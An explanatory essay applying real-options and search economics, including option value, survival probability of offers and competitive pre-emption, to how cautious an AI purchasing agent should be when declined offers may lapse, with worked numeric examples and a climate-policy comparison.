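# Should an AI agent be more or less cautious when the options it declines disappear?

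## The choice, and three things "cautious" can mean

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using outside tools such as web browsers and payment systems. Many of the opportunities it meets do not last. A discount may expire, or another buyer may get there first. Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied similar choices faced by people and firms, asking when it is better to wait before taking an irreversible step, and when someone looking through offers should stop and accept one. Both questions bear on how cautious an AI agent should be, and the answers depend heavily on what happens to an option after the agent declines it.

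An AI agent buys software for a company, and a vendor offers it a non-refundable contract for a data service. With probability 0.6, the service will work with the company's systems and the contract will be worth 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) after subtracting the price. With probability 0.4, it won't work and the company will lose 100. One period later, say next week, a compatibility report will show whether the service works with the company's systems, whatever the agent does in the meantime. The vendor may withdraw the offer before then.

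Agents with this kind of authority already exist. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, describes Amazon tools that let companies give an agent a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president in charge of the marketplace, told Shao that speed matters most at present. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals while companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

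Companies buying software also routinely wait for better information. Before a company signs, its security team often checks the vendor against 50 to 60 requirements, and the head of one compliance firm told Shao that doing this by hand has meant weeks of back-and-forth. In a June 2026 survey that Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers said these reviews caused the most delay after they chose a vendor. AI tools can shorten the review considerably, but some wait usually remains, and the offer has to stay open until it ends.

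### The three moves

The agent can do one of three things today.

- It can take the contract. The company pays, the report comes out a week later, and the company ends up at +100 or −100 with no way back.
- It can refuse, which means deciding against the contract for good. The company ends up at 0, whether the contract would have been good or bad.
- It can defer, which means putting off the decision, to learn more or to let someone else decide. A week passes and the report comes out. If the offer still stands, the agent chooses again between taking and refusing, this time knowing whether the contract is good. If the vendor has withdrawn the offer, the company ends up at 0.

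Whether an agent refuses or defers, the opportunity it could have taken but did not is a declined option. Someone who saw only that the agent had not signed today could not tell which it had done. An agent that defers may get a second decision, which an agent that refuses has given up.

The tree is based on three simplifying assumptions: waiting has no downside for the company except the risk of losing the offer, the vendor does not change the price, and the offer is equally likely to disappear whether the contract is good or bad. The last is probably the least realistic. If rival buyers can recognise a good contract, good contracts will go faster than bad ones, and the offers still open next week will tend to be bad.

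The usual way to compare the moves is by expected value, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Taking the contract today has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20, and refusing has an expected value of 0. This contract will either gain 100 or lose 100, but the company would average about 20 per contract if the agent signed a great many like it. An agent that uses only expected value ignores how far apart the possible results are, so it ranks this contract equal to a certain gain of 20.

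Deferring is harder to value because its result depends on what the agent does with what it learns. The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do if it learns something before choosing than if it has to choose without it. Information has this value only if it can change the choice. If the agent would sign the contract regardless of what was in the compatibility report, the report is worth nothing to this decision. The report is also worth nothing if it arrives too late to use, as when the vendor has sold the contract to somebody else by the time the agent learns it was a good one.

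### Recall and the survival probability

Whether the report arrives in time depends on recall, the ability to go back and take an option declined earlier. The term comes from search theory, the part of economics that studies people who get offers one after another, such as job seekers and house hunters. In *Optimal Stopping Problem with Uncertain Recall*, Ikuta (1988) observed that almost all earlier models assumed either that an offer the searcher passed up was gone forever (no recall) or that it stayed open forever (recall).

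Real offers mostly fall in between. In Ikuta's example, a house hunter who holds off on a house in the hope of a better one risks losing it to another buyer. A job seeker who puts off answering an employer may lose the offer to another applicant. If a manufacturer is slow to choose among its new products, a competitor may release something similar first.

Ikuta's model gives each past offer its own chance of disappearing. An offer that the searcher passed up *j* periods ago, and that is still open now, becomes unavailable by the next period with a known probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub>. This risk can rise or fall as an offer ages, and past some fixed age every offer is certain to disappear. The purchasing agent needs only the probability for a fresh offer, *p*<sub>0</sub>. The survival probability, *q* = 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>, is the chance that an option not taken now can still be taken at the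 next decision. The agent has full recall for one period when *q* = 1 and faces a now-or-never choice when *q* = 0. In a now-or-never choice, an option not taken at once is lost, so deferring leaves the company exactly where refusing would.

Ikuta also assumes that the searcher knows these probabilities and can check at no cost whether an old offer still stands. A purchasing agent will often have to estimate *q*, partly because *q* may depend on what others in the market are doing. Platt and Akin (2012), in *A theory of search with recall and uncertain deadlines*, model a market in which buyers have a deadline and do not know whether past price quotes will still be available. Sellers cannot see how long a buyer has left or which quotes the buyer already holds. In some equilibria buyers wait until the deadline, and in others they accept any offer immediately.

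The seller often sets *q*. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) studies sales techniques that make it hard for a customer to come back after looking elsewhere. The most extreme is the exploding offer, which lapses unless the customer accepts it on the spot. The paper reports that judges have hired law clerks this way, with offers that sometimes lasted no longer than the phone call. A milder technique is the buy-now discount. For example, a landlord asks $900 a month for an apartment but will take $850 from a tenant who agrees immediately. A seller can also, in effect, sell the customer a higher *q*, as a kitchen installation company did when it asked for a £50 deposit "to hold the price".

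In Armstrong and Zhou's model of a single seller, buy-now discounts and deposits are profitable under fairly mild conditions on demand, while exploding offers require stricter conditions. An offer can also become now-or-never without an announced deadline. If coming back takes a little time or trouble, a buyer who does so has shown that there was nothing better elsewhere, so the seller can charge slightly more than the buyer expected and still make the sale. Buyers foresee this, but the same reasoning applies at the higher price, and at the next one, until nobody comes back, even though the offer formally remains open. For the purchasing agent, *q* should therefore mean the chance that the contract is still available *at today's price*.

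Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate. Armstrong and Zhou quote the case of a vacuum cleaner company that trained its salespeople to claim that company policy forbade a second visit. An agent that believed every such claim would set *q* at 0 far too often, and anyone who knew this could rush it into signing.

### Irreversible on both sides

An irreversible step is one that is impossible, or too costly, to undo later. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. The economic sense is the natural one for a contract, and in that sense irreversibility is a matter of degree. A contract that the company can cancel for a fee of 10 is a little irreversible, while one with a fee of 90 is nearly as binding as the non-refundable contract.

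Not signing can be irreversible too, so it may not be the safe choice that keeps every option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written a series of papers on irreversible harm, mostly about the environment, that support this. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is in one sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, the oil it would have produced in those years is not available then. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) adds that sometimes every course of action risks irreversible harm, and that regulation meant to prevent one such harm may cause another.

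If every loss counts as irreversible, the word no longer distinguishes one choice from another, so Sunstein looks for narrower meanings. In the economic sense, an irreversible step removes flexibility that might be useful once more information arrives. The other sense comes from environmental ethics and concerns losses that are different in kind, such as the extinction of a species, which no sum of money quite matches. Only the economic sense applies to the purchasing agent, and both of its moves can be irreversible in that sense. Signing is irreversible because the contract is non-refundable. Declining is irreversible to the extent that the offer will not survive, so 1 − *q* is a rough measure of its irreversibility. At *q* = 0.9 the agent can decline today and very probably change its mind next week, while at *q* = 0 declining is as final as signing.

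### Three meanings of caution

Someone who tells the purchasing agent to be more cautious might mean any of three things, and they do not always go together.

In the first sense, a cautious agent should demand a higher expected gain before it takes an irreversible step. It signs only if the expected value exceeds zero by some margin, perhaps 30 or 50, to make up for the flexibility it loses by signing. Sunstein (2008) calls the environmental version of this an "irreversibility premium", and Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes it as paying extra to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The reasoning is based on option value, the worth of being able to decide later.

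This first kind of caution sometimes means acting early. In Sunstein's main example, climate change, the cautious course is to cut emissions early, because gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries leave later generations with fewer choices. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent might be paying the vendor a deposit to keep the offer open until the report comes out.

The second meaning is that the agent should give extra weight to bad outcomes or to its uncertainty about the probabilities. The loss of 100 might matter more to the agent than the gain of 100, as it would to a small company that could not survive the loss. Or the agent might distrust the figure of 0.6. If all it knows is that the chance of a good contract lies between 0.45 and 0.75, and it plans for the low end, signing has an expected value of −10 instead of 20. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty, about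 the probabilities themselves, ambiguity. Sunstein (2006) relies on the same distinction in a separate principle for catastrophic risks, which calls for special precautions against the worst case.

This sort of precaution requires deciding which outcomes count as bad. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, objects that trying to take precautions against everything forbids every step, including doing nothing. The purchasing agent can face the same problem. The worst result of signing is a loss of 100, and the worst result of refusing is having turned down a contract that would have brought in 100. What a cautious agent does depends heavily on whether the second result counts as a bad outcome or merely the absence of a good one, and the word "cautious" doesn't specify which.

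In the third sense, a cautious agent hands the decision to a person. This has little to do with margins or weights. An agent that goes strictly by expected value could still be required to get approval for every purchase, and one that is very averse to losses could never ask anybody. Yanchyshyn told Shao that companies can insist on a human handoff for everything or let agents buy certain categories of product entirely on their own. A vice president at the compliance firm Vanta expects agents to handle more of the small, frequent purchases by themselves, but thinks a person will always be involved in deals of seven figures and up.

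OpenAI (2025) sets similar expectations in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An agent therefore has to judge when a gap in its instructions is large enough to justify a question. Asking is a form of deferring, and the offer may lapse before the person answers.

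Whether a vanishing offer should make the agent more or less cautious can depend on which of the three meanings we use. Suppose the vendor credibly announces that the offer closes tonight, so that *q* drops from 1 to 0. The chance of a bad contract is still 0.4 and the loss is still 100, so an agent that gives extra weight to losses has the same reason to do so as before. An agent that must get approval for large contracts now needs to know whether anyone will reply by tonight, and what it may do if nobody does. An agent that was holding out for a margin of 30 because it could come back next week with the report in hand no longer has that reason to hold out.

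## The value of waiting depends on the option staying open

The margin that the purchasing agent was holding out for comes from an argument that environmental economists developed in the 1970s about when a government should build on wild land. Under a conventional cost-benefit analysis, a project goes ahead if its expected gains exceed its expected losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this test allows too many projects when the building can't be undone and better information is coming. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later worked out how the benefit that the test omits relates to the value of information.

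### The four premises

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the argument using a single tract of wild land and two periods, the present and the future. In each period, a planner decides whether to develop the land. The argument depends on four premises.

1. The planner does not know what the land will be worth later, either developed or wild.
2. Development is irreversible. If the planner develops the land now, it stays developed.
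3. The planner will learn. By the start of the second period the uncertainty has gone.
4. The choice will still be there. If the planner leaves the land wild now, both uses remain possible later.

Fisher and Hanemann attach what they describe as a very important condition to the third premise: what the planner learns must not depend on developing the land. They think this is reasonable for a wild species that might have medical or agricultural uses, because people discover those uses by studying the species, not by building on its habitat. If the planner could learn only by developing, waiting would bring no information.

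The fourth premise, that a delayed decision can still go either way, is easy to overlook. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more, but assumes this premise without stating it. Fisher (1997) does state it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asking the reader to suppose that an opportunity passed up in the first period will be available in the second. This is a safe assumption for a government deciding about public land, since nobody else can develop the land first.

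The conclusion follows from comparing two planners. One develops now and gets whatever the developed land turns out to be worth. The other waits, learns what each use is worth, and then picks the better one. Choosing after learning the values gives an average payoff at least as high as choosing the use with the higher average value in advance (an instance of Jensen's inequality). The difference is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning before the next decision, given that the planner postpones the irreversible step. Even a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about averages should count it as a benefit of leaving the land alone.

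Fisher and Hanemann use a partly hypothetical case to show how large quasi-option value might be. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, and plant breeders hoped to cross it with ordinary corn. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any benefit and a 90% chance that developing it does. The expected future benefit is then $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion. The planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

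The argument is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need changing if the planner can develop part of the land. This complication does not arise for the purchasing agent, which either signs or does not.

With *q* = 1, the agent's contract meets all four premises. If the agent waits for the compatibility report, it signs in the 60% of cases where the contract is good and walks away in the rest, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 on average. Signing today is worth 20. Each premise matters to this comparison:

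- Without uncertainty, there is nothing to wait for. An agent that already knew the contract was good would sign today for a gain of 100.
- Without irreversibility, the agent can sign today and cancel if the report is bad. With a full refund this is worth 60, the same as waiting, and the agent runs no risk of losing the offer. With a cancellation fee of 10 it is worth 56, and with a fee of 90 it is worth 24.
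- Without learning, the agent would know no more next week than it does now. Waiting would be worth 20, the same as signing today.
- Without availability, the report arrives after the offer has gone. Waiting is worth 0, and the agent should sign today.

### Dixit and Pindyck's version

Economists who study business investment reached a similar conclusion using ideas from finance. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory is in much the same position, because it can pay for construction or keep its money. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* popularized this approach.

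Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has a net present value (NPV) of $300. NPV is the expected gain from acting now compared with never acting, and business schools usually teach students to invest whenever it is positive.

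But suppose the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises. Half the time it builds a factory worth $1,650 for $800, and half the time it does nothing. Discounted to today, this plan is worth $386, which is $86 more than building now. That $86 is the value of the flexibility to wait, and it makes building now a mistake even though the NPV is positive.

Pindyck then points out that a company that could invest only today or never should invest today. It has no option to wait that investing would give up, so the usual NPV rule is correct. He writes that an extra cost of acting now requires both "irreversibility, and the ability to invest in the future as an alternative". Irreversibility should affect the decision less when there is less time to delay, such as when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.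 Mason and Weeds explain that the NPV rule is generally wrong because it "considers only a now-or-never decision", an objection that doesn't apply when the decision really is now or never.

The $86 is an example of the Dixit-Pindyck option value, which is the extra value of being able to act now or later rather than only now or never. It closely resembles the quasi-option value, and Fisher argued that the two were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from acting later rather than now when the delay brings no new information.

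For the factory, the second part is a loss. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) uses a version of Pindyck's factory with all the dollar amounts doubled, so building now is worth $600 and waiting is worth $773. The quasi-option value is $227, because a company that had to wait without learning anything would expect only about $545. The company also loses about $55 by starting a year late, and subtracting this loss leaves a Dixit-Pindyck value of $173.

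*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the two values in general terms. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision maker postpones the step. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of being able to postpone, given that the decision maker will learn. The quasi-option value can be positive even when postponing is a mistake, because useful information may still not be worth the wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero whenever acting now is best.

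### Solving the contract

Traeger's model has two periods and compares three situations in which a decision maker does not act today. For the purchasing agent with *q* = 1, they are:

- The agent can never sign. This is worth 0.
- The agent can sign next week but will learn nothing in the meantime. This is worth 20.
- The agent can sign next week after reading the report. This is worth 60.

Signing today is worth 20 in every case because it leaves no later choice to improve. The NPV is therefore 20 − 0 = 20. The quasi-option value, which is the improvement from having the report, is 60 − 20 = 40. Traeger also defines a simple option value, the value of being able to act later without learning anything, which here is 20 − 0 = 20.

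Traeger proves that a decision maker who foresees all this does strictly better by acting now only if

NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value.

For the contract, 20 is less than 40 + 20, so the agent should wait.

A decision maker should compare the NPV with the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value, as one of Traeger's examples shows. A project costs 1 and will turn out to be worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. If the decision maker waits a period, the results count for only a fraction β of what they would count for today. The simple option value is then β and the quasi-option value is β/2, so the decision maker should wait if their sum, 1.5β, is more than 1, which requires β to be above 2/3. Someone who compared the NPV with the quasi-option value alone would never wait, because β/2 is always less than 1.

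The survival probability plays the same role in the contract as β does in Traeger's example. If the offer survives until next week with probability *q*, everything the agent could gain by waiting is multiplied by *q*. Learning is worth 40*q* and being able to act later is worth 20*q*, so waiting is worth 60*q* in total. Signing today is still worth 20.

| Survival probability *q* | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Value of waiting | Dixit-Pindyck option value | Better move |
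|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | Wait |
| 1/3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20 | 0 | Either |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | Sign |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sign |

The agent should sign today if *q* is below 1/3. Waiting saves the company from the bad contract, which is an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. But the company loses the good contract if the offer lapses, which is an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × 60. The second loss is larger than the first when the chance of losing the offer, 1 − *q*, is more than 2/3.

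The two option values reach zero at different levels of *q*. The Dixit-Pindyck value reaches zero at *q* = 1/3, because at or below that level the best plan is to sign today, which the agent could also do in a now-or-never choice. The quasi-option value is still positive at *q* = 0.2, because an agent that waited would have some chance of using the report. At *q* = 0 both values are zero, and the plain NPV rule is correct.

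The margin the agent should ask for also depends on *q*, the chance that the offer lasts the week. If the chance of a good contract and the gain from one stay the same while the possible loss varies, signing today makes sense only if the NPV exceeds 60*q*. That margin is 30 for an offer with an even chance of lasting the week and zero for one that closes tonight.

#### Which survival probability, and how sure?

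The table assumes that good and bad contracts are equally likely to disappear. Suppose instead that a good contract survives the week with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.8. Half of all offers then survive, so an agent that used *q* = 0.5 would value waiting at 30 and put off signing. But the agent would never sign a bad contract after reading the report, so it gains nothing from the bad ones staying open. Waiting is actually worth 0.3 × 60 = 18, slightly less than signing today.

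The agent may also doubt that the deadline is real, as the customers of Armstrong and Zhou's vacuum cleaner company had reason to. Suppose a vendor announces that the offer closes tonight, and the agent thinks this is true with probability *x*. If the offer lapses when the announcement is true and stays open when it is false, the survival probability is 1 − *x*, and the agent should sign only if *x* is above 2/3. Believing a false deadline costs the company an average of 40, because the agent signs for 20 when it could have waited for an average of 60. Ignoring a true deadline costs 20. The agent would therefore sign too readily if it signed whenever a deadline seemed more likely than not to be real.

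### When the offer can lapse at any moment

The contract has one later decision date, next week, but many investments have no set date. A company could build a factory on any day until it loses the chance, which might also happen on any day. McDonald and Siegel (1982) solved this version of the problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Pindyck presents it as one of the basic models of irreversible investment.

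In the simplest case, a project has a fixed cost *F*. If the company invested today, it would get something worth *V*. The company knows *V* today, but *V* moves up and down at random. Its average rate of growth is called the drift, and the size of its typical yearly movement, as a proportion of *V*, is the volatility. The company chooses some level *C* and invests the first time *V* reaches it. A higher *C* means a larger profit, *C* − *F*, but a longer wait. If *V* starts at *V*<sub>0</sub>, the plan is worth

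(*C* − *F*) × (*V*<sub>0</sub>/*C*)<sup>*b*</sup>.

The second factor is what a dollar received on reaching *C* is worth today, on average. The exponent *b* is greater than 1 and depends on the discount rate, the drift and the volatility. A larger *b* means a heavier penalty for aiming high. Choosing *C* to make the whole expression as large as possible gives a simple rule: invest when the ratio of value to cost reaches

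*C*/*F* = *b*/(*b* − 1).

With zero drift, *b* is the positive solution of *b*(*b* − 1) = 2 × (discount rate)/(volatility)². If the discount rate is 0.04 and the volatility is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so *b* = 2 and the required ratio is 2. The company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel point out that a ratio of 2 arises with fairly ordinary numbers. More uncertainty raises the ratio, to about 2.8 at a volatility of 0.3.

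So far the company can wait forever. McDonald and Siegel then let the value of the project drop suddenly to zero, at which point the opportunity is worthless. Let *h* be the rate of loss per year, so that the chance of the opportunity surviving a year is *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>. An opportunity with *h* = 0.2, for example, has about an 82% chance of lasting a year. The effect on the solution is simply to add *h* to the discount rate. This makes sense because the company collects a future profit only if the opportunity lasts that long, so the chance of losing it reduces the expected profit year by year, much as discounting does. With the same numbers as before,

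*b*(*b* − 1) = 2(0.04 + *h*)/0.04.

The last column below gives the value of holding the opportunity, per dollar of cost, when the project is worth exactly what it costs, so investing today would gain nothing.

| Rate of loss *h* | Average time until the opportunity disappears | *b* | Required ratio of value to cost | Value of the opportunity when *V* = *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 2 | 2.00 | $0.25 |
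| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 3 | 1.50 | $0.15 |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 4 | 1.33 | $0.11 |
| 1.00 | 1 year | 7.7 | 1.15 | $0.05 |

Even a modest risk of losing the opportunity greatly reduces the required margin over cost, which falls from 100% to 50% when the opportunity lasts 12.5 years on average. As *h* grows without limit, the ratio approaches 1 and the opportunity to wait becomes worthless. Pindyck obtains the same limit with a more general cost of delay, which can include revenue that the company misses while it waits.

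A gradual decline in an option's value also reduces the value of waiting, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. McDonald and Siegel calculate that if a project's value is likely to shrink by 25% over the next year, the company may still do best to wait until that value exceeds the project's cost by as much as 20%.

An agent should not copy the ratios in the table into its own purchasing rules, because news about the project arrives slowly in McDonald and Siegel's model, as the project's value drifts over the years. The compatibility report resolves the uncertainty in a week, so a week of waiting is worth far more to the purchasing agent than to the company in the model. The agent should therefore wait even when the offer has only an even chance of surviving. As in the model, though, the margin shrinks as the risk of loss rises, and it disappears when the option cannot outlast the decision.

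### Losing the option to a competitor

Competitors are one source of *h*. McDonald and Siegel describe an inventor with no patent who is waiting to launch a product. Meanwhile, someone else may bring out a better or cheaper version and make the product worthless. Economists use the term "pre-emption" for a firm taking an opportunity before a rival can.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) reviews research on how competition changes the value of waiting. In an early approach, Lenos Trigeorgis modelled the arrival of competitors as a random event that suddenly removes part of a project's value. This works much like *h* in the model above and also favours investing earlier. Its weakness is that the modeller has to supply the rate of loss. The approach doesn't explain why competitors enter when they do, or how they might react to what the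 company does.

Later models have the firms respond to each other. In a model that Frank Smets developed and Dixit and Pindyck simplified, two identical firms can enter a new market. Whichever enters first earns monopoly profits until the other follows. Over a certain range of demand, being first is worth more than being second, so each firm wants to enter just before its rival. If one plans to enter in June, the other will plan for May, and so on, until being first is no better than being second. The first firm still waits for a positive margin but invests earlier than a monopolist would.

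A firm may also not know how eager its rival is. Bart Lambrecht and William Perraudin modelled two firms that each know their own investment cost and can only guess at the other's, where the first to invest takes the whole market. In their solution, the required ratio changes from *b*/(*b* − 1) to

(*b* + *H*)/(*b* − 1 + *H*).

Here *H* measures the danger that the rival moves first as demand reaches new highs. If *H* = 1, a 1% rise in demand to a new high brings a 1% chance that the rival invests. With *b* = 2, the required ratio is 2 if *H* = 0, 1.5 if *H* = 1 and 1.33 if *H* = 2. These match the ratios in the first three rows of the table because *H* also works by increasing *b*. In general, the ratio lies between that of a firm with no rivals and that of a firm that invests as soon as its NPV reaches zero.

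Competition can lead firms to invest when net present value (NPV) is barely above zero. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two identical firms where the first to act gets everything. Neither waits for a larger payoff, because the other would invest first for a slightly smaller one. They invest as soon as the payoff becomes even slightly positive, and in Weeds's words "the traditional NPV rule resurfaces". Grenadier (2002) finds that competition among several firms "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait".

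Competition does not always have this effect. In Weeds's model, two firms can each start a research project, and the first to make the discovery gets a patent. Starting first does not guarantee winning, because the discovery comes at a random time, and it may prompt the rival to start at once, which sets off an expensive race. So under some conditions both firms wait longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone begins the sprint.

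Adding a competitor can also delay the first investment. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a model by Romain Bouis and others in which the first of three firms to invest does so later than the first of two would. The third firm makes the second invest sooner, so the first expects a shorter monopoly. The first firm still invests earlier than it would with no rivals.

Other buyers matter to the purchasing agent mainly if a purchase by one of them would remove the offer. If two companies want the same exclusive licence, the first to sign gets it, which is close to Weeds's winner-takes-all case. But a vendor can sell an ordinary software subscription to both companies, so other buyers pose little risk and *q* will depend mainly on the vendor's prices and deadlines. An agent that treated every interested buyer as a competitor would needlessly give up the value of the report in such cases.

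### Does irreversibility call for a higher threshold?

These results bear on a common argument for making AI agents cautious. In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that some tasks, such as sentencing defendants or planning cancer treatment, resist automation even though people do them entirely on computers. According to Li, one of five features that make these tasks difficult is that their consequences cannot be undone. Citing Dixit and Pindyck, Li concludes that rational choice under irreversibility "demands a substantially elevated threshold for action".

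Li's summary of Dixit and Pindyck limits this conclusion to commitments that are irreversible, uncertain in outcome and "discretionary in timing". If the agent cannot choose when to act, the option-value argument gives no reason for a higher threshold, even when the action is irreversible. If the agent can choose but might lose the opportunity by waiting, the threshold should be somewhat higher, by an amount that depends on the risk of losing it.

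Some of Li's examples do leave the decision maker free to wait. Li mentions that a 75-year-old with early-stage cancer may prefer watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor the disease and may treat it later. The argument for a higher threshold applies fairly well here, because treatment has lasting effects, monitoring brings information, and the option to treat usually stays open for a time.

The argument for waiting applies much less well to Li's case about content moderation. During a disputed election in a country with a recent history of ethnic violence, users share a post two million times in four hours. The post may be an incitement to violence or a legitimate protest, and a classifier flags it with 73% confidence. Li rates the irreversibility as high because removing the post silences a political voice, while leaving it up may contribute to violence. A moderator who waits a day for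 an expert in the regional dialect can still remove the post, but it will be too late to prevent most of the spread. The value of waiting therefore gives the moderator little reason to set a high threshold for removal, and a full answer also has to count the losses from not acting.

Li also claims that irreversibility creates a contradiction for AI systems built to maximise expected utility, because they will commit too early. This is a fair criticism of a system that treats each decision as its only one. But McDonald and Siegel's threshold and Traeger's rule both come from maximising expected value. The maximiser in these models waits because its calculation includes its later choices and what it will know when it makes them. The purchasing agent prefers 60 to 20 without any extra dislike of irreversible steps. When *q* = 0, there are no later choices to include, so the one-shot calculation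 that Li criticises gives the right answer.

Li may still be right that people should lead on these tasks, because two of Li's other reasons don't depend on being able to act later. Li cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought we should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when they are irreversible. Li also argues that some decisions need a human who is personally responsible for them.

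### A bad offer stays bad

If an option will disappear when an agent declines it, the agent has no reason to wait, but it still has reason to turn down a bad offer. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the required ratio of a project's value to its cost never falls below 1, however quickly the opportunity is disappearing, so a project worth less than it costs is never worth taking.

The same is true of the contract. If the loss from a bad contract is 140 instead of 100, the NPV is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 140 = 4. Waiting is still worth 60*q*, because an agent that has read the report never signs a bad contract. With an offer this close to break-even, the agent should sign today only if *q* is below about 0.07, which means the offer is almost certain to disappear.

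Now suppose the loss is 160. The NPV is −4, and no value of *q* makes signing today the best move. If the offer stays open, the agent should wait for the report, which may well show that the contract is good. If the offer closes tonight, the agent should refuse it. The deadline hurts the company by removing the chance to find out more, but signing would leave it even worse off.

A vendor can therefore use a deadline to persuade an agent to sign a contract that the agent thinks is worth having but wants to check first. The deadline should not sway an agent that already expects the contract to lose money. If it does, the agent has confused the loss of the option to sign with the value of the contract.

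Comparing the offer with zero assumes that declining leaves the company no worse off, and that signing would not use up money or capacity it could need for a better offer later. If either assumption fails, the agent has to work out what declining is worth before it can tell whether the offer is bad.

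## When acting and declining are both irreversible

Declining the software contract leaves the company where it was, so the purchasing agent could compare every offer with zero. In many other decisions, the situation changes even if no one acts. A government that delays cutting emissions keeps adding greenhouse gas to the atmosphere, and a patient who delays surgery may have a tumour that keeps growing. The rule "avoid the irreversible step" can't settle these cases because it rules out both options. Anyone who still gets an answer from it has probably considered only whether acting is irreversible.

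The contract shows what to compare instead. Suppose the company can cancel for a fee *f* after it reads the compatibility report. Signing today then costs 0.4*f* in fees on average, while waiting costs 60(1 − *q*) in good contracts that the vendor withdraws. The agent should sign today if

60(1 − *q*) > 0.4*f*.

If the contract is non-refundable, *f* = 100 and the threshold is *q* = 1/3, as before. With a fee of 10, the agent should sign unless the offer has more than a 93% chance of still being open at the end of the week. Signing and waiting are both partly irreversible, and the decision depends on how likely each is to be a mistake and how much the agent would lose if it were.

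### Climate policy

Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate change. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, noted that much climate damage is irreversible and that the investments needed to limit it are often sunk, meaning the money can't be recovered. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, Narain and Fisher (1999) write that a policymaker wants to avoid both having paid to cut emissions if the damage turns out to be negligible and having let greenhouse gases build up if it turns out to be catastrophic.

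*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a simple numerical example of this problem. A policy would end emissions of a pollutant at a sunk cost of $2 billion. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year, and 2% of it decays annually. In ten years the damage will change to either $10 or $30 per ton, with equal probability, and stay there. Adopting the policy now has a net present value of $0.5 billion, but society can also wait ten years and adopt it only if the damage rises to $30 per ton.

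Waiting saves money because society pays later and only half the time, but pollution that nobody can remove accumulates in the meantime. The table compares these two effects, in billions of dollars, for Pindyck's main case and three variations.

| Case | Policy cost saved by waiting | Damage avoided by acting now | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
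| Society can reverse the policy later and recover 90% of its cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 per ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

The case for acting now is stronger when the damage is harder to undo or the spending is easier to undo. More surprisingly, in the last row a worse possible outcome strengthens the case for waiting. Pindyck explains that the average damage is still $20, and only the good outcome affects the value of waiting. If the damage turns out to be high, society will want the policy whether or not it waited, but if the damage is zero, waiting will have saved society $2 billion.

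How cautious to be depends on the kind of uncertainty. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the environment. They found that small uncertainty had no simple effect on when to cut emissions, because the irreversibility of acting and the irreversibility of waiting had opposing effects. When the uncertainty was large enough, they found that society should cut emissions immediately.

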